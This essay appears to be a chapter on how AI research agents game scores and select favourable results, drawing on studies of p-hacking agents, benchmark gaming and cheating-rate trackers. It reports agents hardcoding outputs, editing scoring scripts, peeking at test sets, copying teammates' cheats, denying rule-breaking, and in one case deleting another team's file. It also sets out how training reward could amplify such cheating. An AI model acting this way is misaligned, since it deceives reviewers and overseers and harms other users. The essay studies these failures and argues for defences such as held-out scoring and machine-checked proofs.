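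The correction covers only the agent's choices. If a researcher reads the first result, rewrites the instructions and tries again, replaying the agent will not reveal that the researcher also selected among results.

### Preference without pay

Like researchers who p-hack, these agents tried many analyses, looked at the results before settling on one, scrutinised unwelcome estimates more closely than welcome ones, and wrote reports that reviewers accepted. None was paid for significant results or could lose a job by reporting a null result. Selective reporting therefore does not require career pressure on the analyst.

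The experiments don't entirely remove the influence of people with careers. Language models learn from published research, much of it by researchers who needed significant results, and Gao and Xiao think the agents' choices reflect the disagreements in that literature. If so, an agent could also have learned from it what a publishable finding looks like. People also supplied the beliefs and requests. They did so to test the agents, but a postdoc who needs a paper could make the same requests to further her career. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted its 100 models in about 15 minutes, for $1.68, so she would no longer need much time or skill to search for a publishable result.

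These experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of reward, because the agents gained nothing from a smaller p-value. They responded to a belief or a request. Without either, ten attempts on data with no effect raised the false-positive rate only to about 10%. That is a much smaller failure than the 54–98% in the other experiment, but the two experiments used different tasks and mostly different models, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much a request adds.

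## AI research agents rewarded by a score

The agents that analysed data on immigration and coffee gained nothing from a smaller p-value. Other research agents are instructed to raise an explicit score, such as the accuracy of a model that identifies minerals. Their developers have usually also trained them by rewarding high scores on earlier tasks. These agents therefore work under a reward rule, although they have no pay or career at stake.

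### Gaming in five of twelve tasks

Scientists in many fields use machine-learning models, programs that learn from examples to predict, say, how much carbon a forest will store. They compare these models on benchmarks, each of which has a dataset, a metric such as the size of the prediction errors, and a test set of examples that the model is not supposed to learn from.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked whether AI agents could beat the best published models. They gave an agent the paper behind a benchmark, its code, its data and the metric, and told it to improve the result. In a pilot with 12 tasks from five recent benchmarks, they found severe gaming in five tasks. They sorted it into four kinds, all of which have rough counterparts among human researchers:

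| Kind | What agents did | What people have done |
|---|---|---|
| Selective reporting | Reported the score on a favourable part of the test set as the main result | Reported only some of the outcomes they examined |
| Test-set contamination | Studied errors on the test set, or used it to choose between models | Looked at the p-value before deciding when to stop collecting data |
| Metric manipulation | Called the official metric wrong, invented another or edited the scoring script | Departed from a registered analysis without saying so |
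| Direct hardcoding | Wrote final outputs into the program, or copied predictions from earlier runs | Made up data |

Some of this gaming may have begun as confusion. The published code often lacked a clear definition of the metric, a fixed test set or a complete scoring script, so an agent sometimes had to guess how to score its own work. Zhong and colleagues note that the failures need not involve malicious intent. But while confusion can explain an odd choice of metric, it doesn't explain why an agent would write the answers into its program.

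CarbonGlobe, one of the benchmarks, which tests forecasts of forest carbon, had itself made a similar mistake. It saved several versions of its model during training and used the test set to choose between them. When Zhong and colleagues made the choice with separate data, the error rose from 0.571 to 0.604. An agent that lowered the error from 0.604 to 0.571 would have been credited with a 5.5% improvement. Part of the difference arose because Zhong and colleagues had to set aside a tenth of the training data to make the choice.

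### Keeping the test set out of reach

Suppose an agent tries 100 versions of a model that would each be right 80% of the time on new cases. On a test set of 1,000 cases, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 100 will score about 83%. An agent that uses the test set to pick the winner will report a false gain of about three points. If the agent picks the winner on one set of data and someone else scores it on another, the score will be about 80%.

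Held-out scoring exposes false gains that come from chance patterns in the available data. Because those patterns no longer raise the final score, the agent does best by finding improvements that carry over to new cases.

For their main experiment, Zhong and colleagues prepared 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks in 11 scientific fields. They reproduced each published result, fixed the splits between training and test data, and separated the scoring code from the training code. Each agent then had 12 hours and eight powerful processors, but no access to the test set. A second agent scored the submitted model on that set, and a third checked the run's records for cheating. It flagged none of the 80 runs.

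Lax auditing is unlikely to explain the change. Zhong and colleagues had models from three companies recheck the five pilot tasks with known gaming, and all three caught every case. The same models rechecked 40 of the new runs and passed them all. However, the pilot cases were fairly blatant, and Zhong and colleagues accept that an audit could miss an agent that had rationalised a convenient reading of its task.

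The experiment also changed several things at once. The new instructions prohibited cheating and any use of test data, so the agents may simply have obeyed. Evidence from cybersecurity tests suggests that a prohibition is not enough. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counted how often models broke explicit rules or went beyond the permitted scope in its tests. The five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to Qiezi (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. Some searched the internet for existing solutions, and some attacked systems that were not part of the task. These figures are lower bounds because the institute's automated monitor may have missed cases.

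Held-out scoring depends less on the agent's obedience than a prohibition does. An agent can't study a test set it can't access, and it gains nothing by editing a scoring script that someone else will replace. Zhong and colleagues did not test held-out scoring without the prohibition, so they can't say how much each contributed.

### What the higher scores were worth

At least one of the four agents still beat the reproduced baseline on every benchmark. The average improvement ranged from 4.4% for Codex to 10.4% for Claude Opus.

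Most of the gains came from standard engineering, such as larger models, different training schedules or a better component from someone else's work. On a benchmark of Mars images, Opus replaced one well-known object detector with another, which raised the score for finding cones from 16.5 to 30.4. The change is useful for finding cones on Mars, but it teaches a geologist very little. Agents also overrated such steps. Claude Code repeatedly described a standard way of lowering the learning rate as a creative breakthrough.

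Opus's largest gain came on a benchmark about electricity grids, where it reduced the error by 64%, partly by adding a version of the metric to what the model was trained to minimise. The metric measures how far a predicted grid violates the physical laws of electric circuits, so a model that lowers it on new grids has become better at the actual problem. Training on the metric would be more worrying if it were less closely connected to its purpose.

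An agent can improve its score honestly and still worsen something the metric leaves out. In a further experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave the agents extra instructions that encouraged bolder ideas and better use of the processors. Opus's average gain rose to 20.1%, but on some image benchmarks its new models took more than ten times as long to run as the original, for a modest increase in the score. This broke no rules, because the score did not count running time. Holmstrom and Milgrom would have predicted similar behavior from a worker whose employer measured only accuracy.

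### Selection built into the software

An agent can have access to test results because the system's designers provided them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a whole project, from the idea to the finished paper. Developers have since released much stronger language models, so the audit is a poor guide to how often current agents make such mistakes, but it is more useful for showing how the mistakes can arise.

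Luo and colleagues invented a task that no model could have seen in training. The systems had to sort sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. To check whether the systems used the test answers, they reversed 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A program that applied the rule perfectly would then match only about 80% or 70% of the test labels, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the answers.

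Neither system did so. The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97–100% in four of its 20 runs, but Luo and colleagues traced these suspicious scores to a different problem. The system had often used only part of the data or created its own dataset, and the paper sometimes failed to mention this. In one Agent Laboratory run, the reason recorded in the log for using a synthetic dataset was faster training or prototyping. Whatever the reason, a reader would have thought the method worked better than it did.

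The next test concerned which results the systems chose to report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five completed experiments whose scores on the training, validation and test data all ranked them in the same order. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left the others alone. A system that ignored the test scores should have made the same choice both times:

| System and choice | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
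|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory chose the best experiment by training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the best experiment by training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst | 0% | 49% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the weakest training and validation scores about half the time. Both systems had a component that compared completed experiments, and their designers had given it access to the test scores. A newer language model might use the scores better, but the designers could remove the problem by withholding them until the choice was final.

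Other choices were arbitrary and did not make the system's results look better. Luo and colleagues offered two equally valid metrics and arranged the test data so that one would look worse. When they listed the shape-based metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering. In those ten, a person trying to impress a journal would probably have reported the other metric.

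Reviewers would struggle to find these faults in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues built a set of projects, half of them with a known fault, and asked a language model to identify the faulty ones. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it read only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

### Agents that reported bad news

Some agents with ample opportunity to select favourable results have not done so. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. They told the agents to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

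Beforehand, seven of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would p-hack or cherry-pick, and four of 11 that they would misreport an experiment's success. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the records of both runs and found no significant reward hacking, by which they meant deceiving a reviewer into giving a high score to an unsupported claim. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. One agent got a result that seemed to overturn its negative finding, then checked the statistics and found an error.

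The definition was narrow. One of the expert reviewers thought the findings were "clearly a result of post hoc choices", which could be a problem even if nobody was deceived. Both agents also put too much weight on the most lenient of several AI reviewing tools. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, although the main agent caught each case. Two projects, and a repeat of one with another company's model, are too few to show that such honesty is typical.

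These agents may have behaved better partly because they had no simple number to raise. An agent can edit a scoring script in seconds, but it can't so easily turn a failed experiment into a paper an expert will accept. The agents responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest and less interesting.

In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, models had to find a string of letters and numbers hidden in the system. Qiezi reports that the models did not always admit breaking the rules when researchers asked them. Reading their written reasoning did not reveal every violation either.

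Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat on the same tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent tasked with freeing up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

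These are not research tasks, so the percentages don't measure how often an agent would distort a study. But they do show that some systems game an exploitable measure far more than others. The highest rate among the 20 models is nearly 80 times the lowest, and career incentives can't explain the difference because none of the models has a career.

### Imitation or reward?

Language models learn from papers by people who needed publications, so career pressure might indirectly influence any of these agents. This explanation fits selective reporting well, since an agent that leaves out an unfavourable result may be copying a habit that career pressure created. CarbonGlobe suggests that an agent could also have learned from published research to use the test set to choose a model.

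Agents copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, many of which could see what their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Yet 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty and they had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. These agents had no teammate's example to copy, although they could have been drawing on something from their training.

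Hardcoded answers are harder to attribute to scientific papers. A paper based on invented data looks much like any other, so a model trained on it will learn how to present results but not how to fake them. But models also learn from computer code, and programmers sometimes write the expected answer into a program to make it pass a test. Hardcoding is therefore evidence against the idea that the habit comes from scientific careers, but not against the idea that models learned it by imitation.

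Reward during training could produce cheating with very little help from imitation. Developers let a model attempt many tasks, score each attempt automatically, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose that honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and that the model cheats in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to how often it passes, the odds of cheating rise fivefold every round:

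odds of cheating after n rounds = (1 ÷ 99) × 5ⁿ

The share of attempts that cheat rises from 1% to about 5%, then 20%, then 56%. Real training is more gradual, and developers try to catch cheats before rewarding them. The first 1% may have come from human text, but it could also have come from trial and error, and in either case the scoring would increase it. Careless methods spread in much the same way among the simulated laboratories, which had no human literature to imitate.

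The spread in Gray Swan's results also favours an explanation based on training. The 20 models presumably learned from much of the same human writing, so imitation alone should have given them more similar rates. Qiezi reports that UK AISI also thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not just on its abilities. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other situations.

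None of this proves that reward caused the gaming in Zhong and colleagues' pilot. Companies may train their models on different texts as well as with different rewards, and a low rate of cheating could mean that a developer had trained out cheating that the model would otherwise have copied from those texts. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with a score it could cheat and one without, then give both the same research tasks.

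Removing competition for careers would not solve the problem even if imitation were its main cause. An agent that had learned to game metrics from ambitious scientists would keep doing so in a laboratory where nobody was competing for a job.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians and AI agents can write a proof in a form that a computer can check, and this check is much harder to game than an accuracy score.

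To produce a machine-checked proof, someone writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the steps before it. It rejects an argument with a gap, even if the accompanying English explanation is convincing.

The check also solves the problem of hidden attempts. A researcher who tests enough effects that do not exist will get some statistically significant results to publish, as with the health survey. But a model that tries to prove 1,000 false statements should end up with no valid proofs, even if it tries each one a thousand times and hides every failure. A reader doesn't need to know about the failures to trust a proof that has passed, but does need to know about them to judge how good the model is.

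However, the computer only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement. If the person or program that translated the problem left out a condition or defined a term too loosely, the proof may be correct but answer an easier question. A proof can also include the difficult step as an extra axiom, so a mathematician has to check the assumptions as well as the statement. This usually takes much less work than checking the whole argument. Claims in the English paper may still go beyond what the code proves, so a referee has to compare the two.

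Checking a proof by computer also doesn't show whether the theorem matters, since a trivial result passes as readily as a solution to a famous problem. A university that paid for each checked proof would therefore need to approve the questions in advance, as a journal does with a Registered Report. Otherwise its mathematicians, or their agents, could collect the money by proving easy theorems that nobody had bothered to state, or by dividing one result into several papers.
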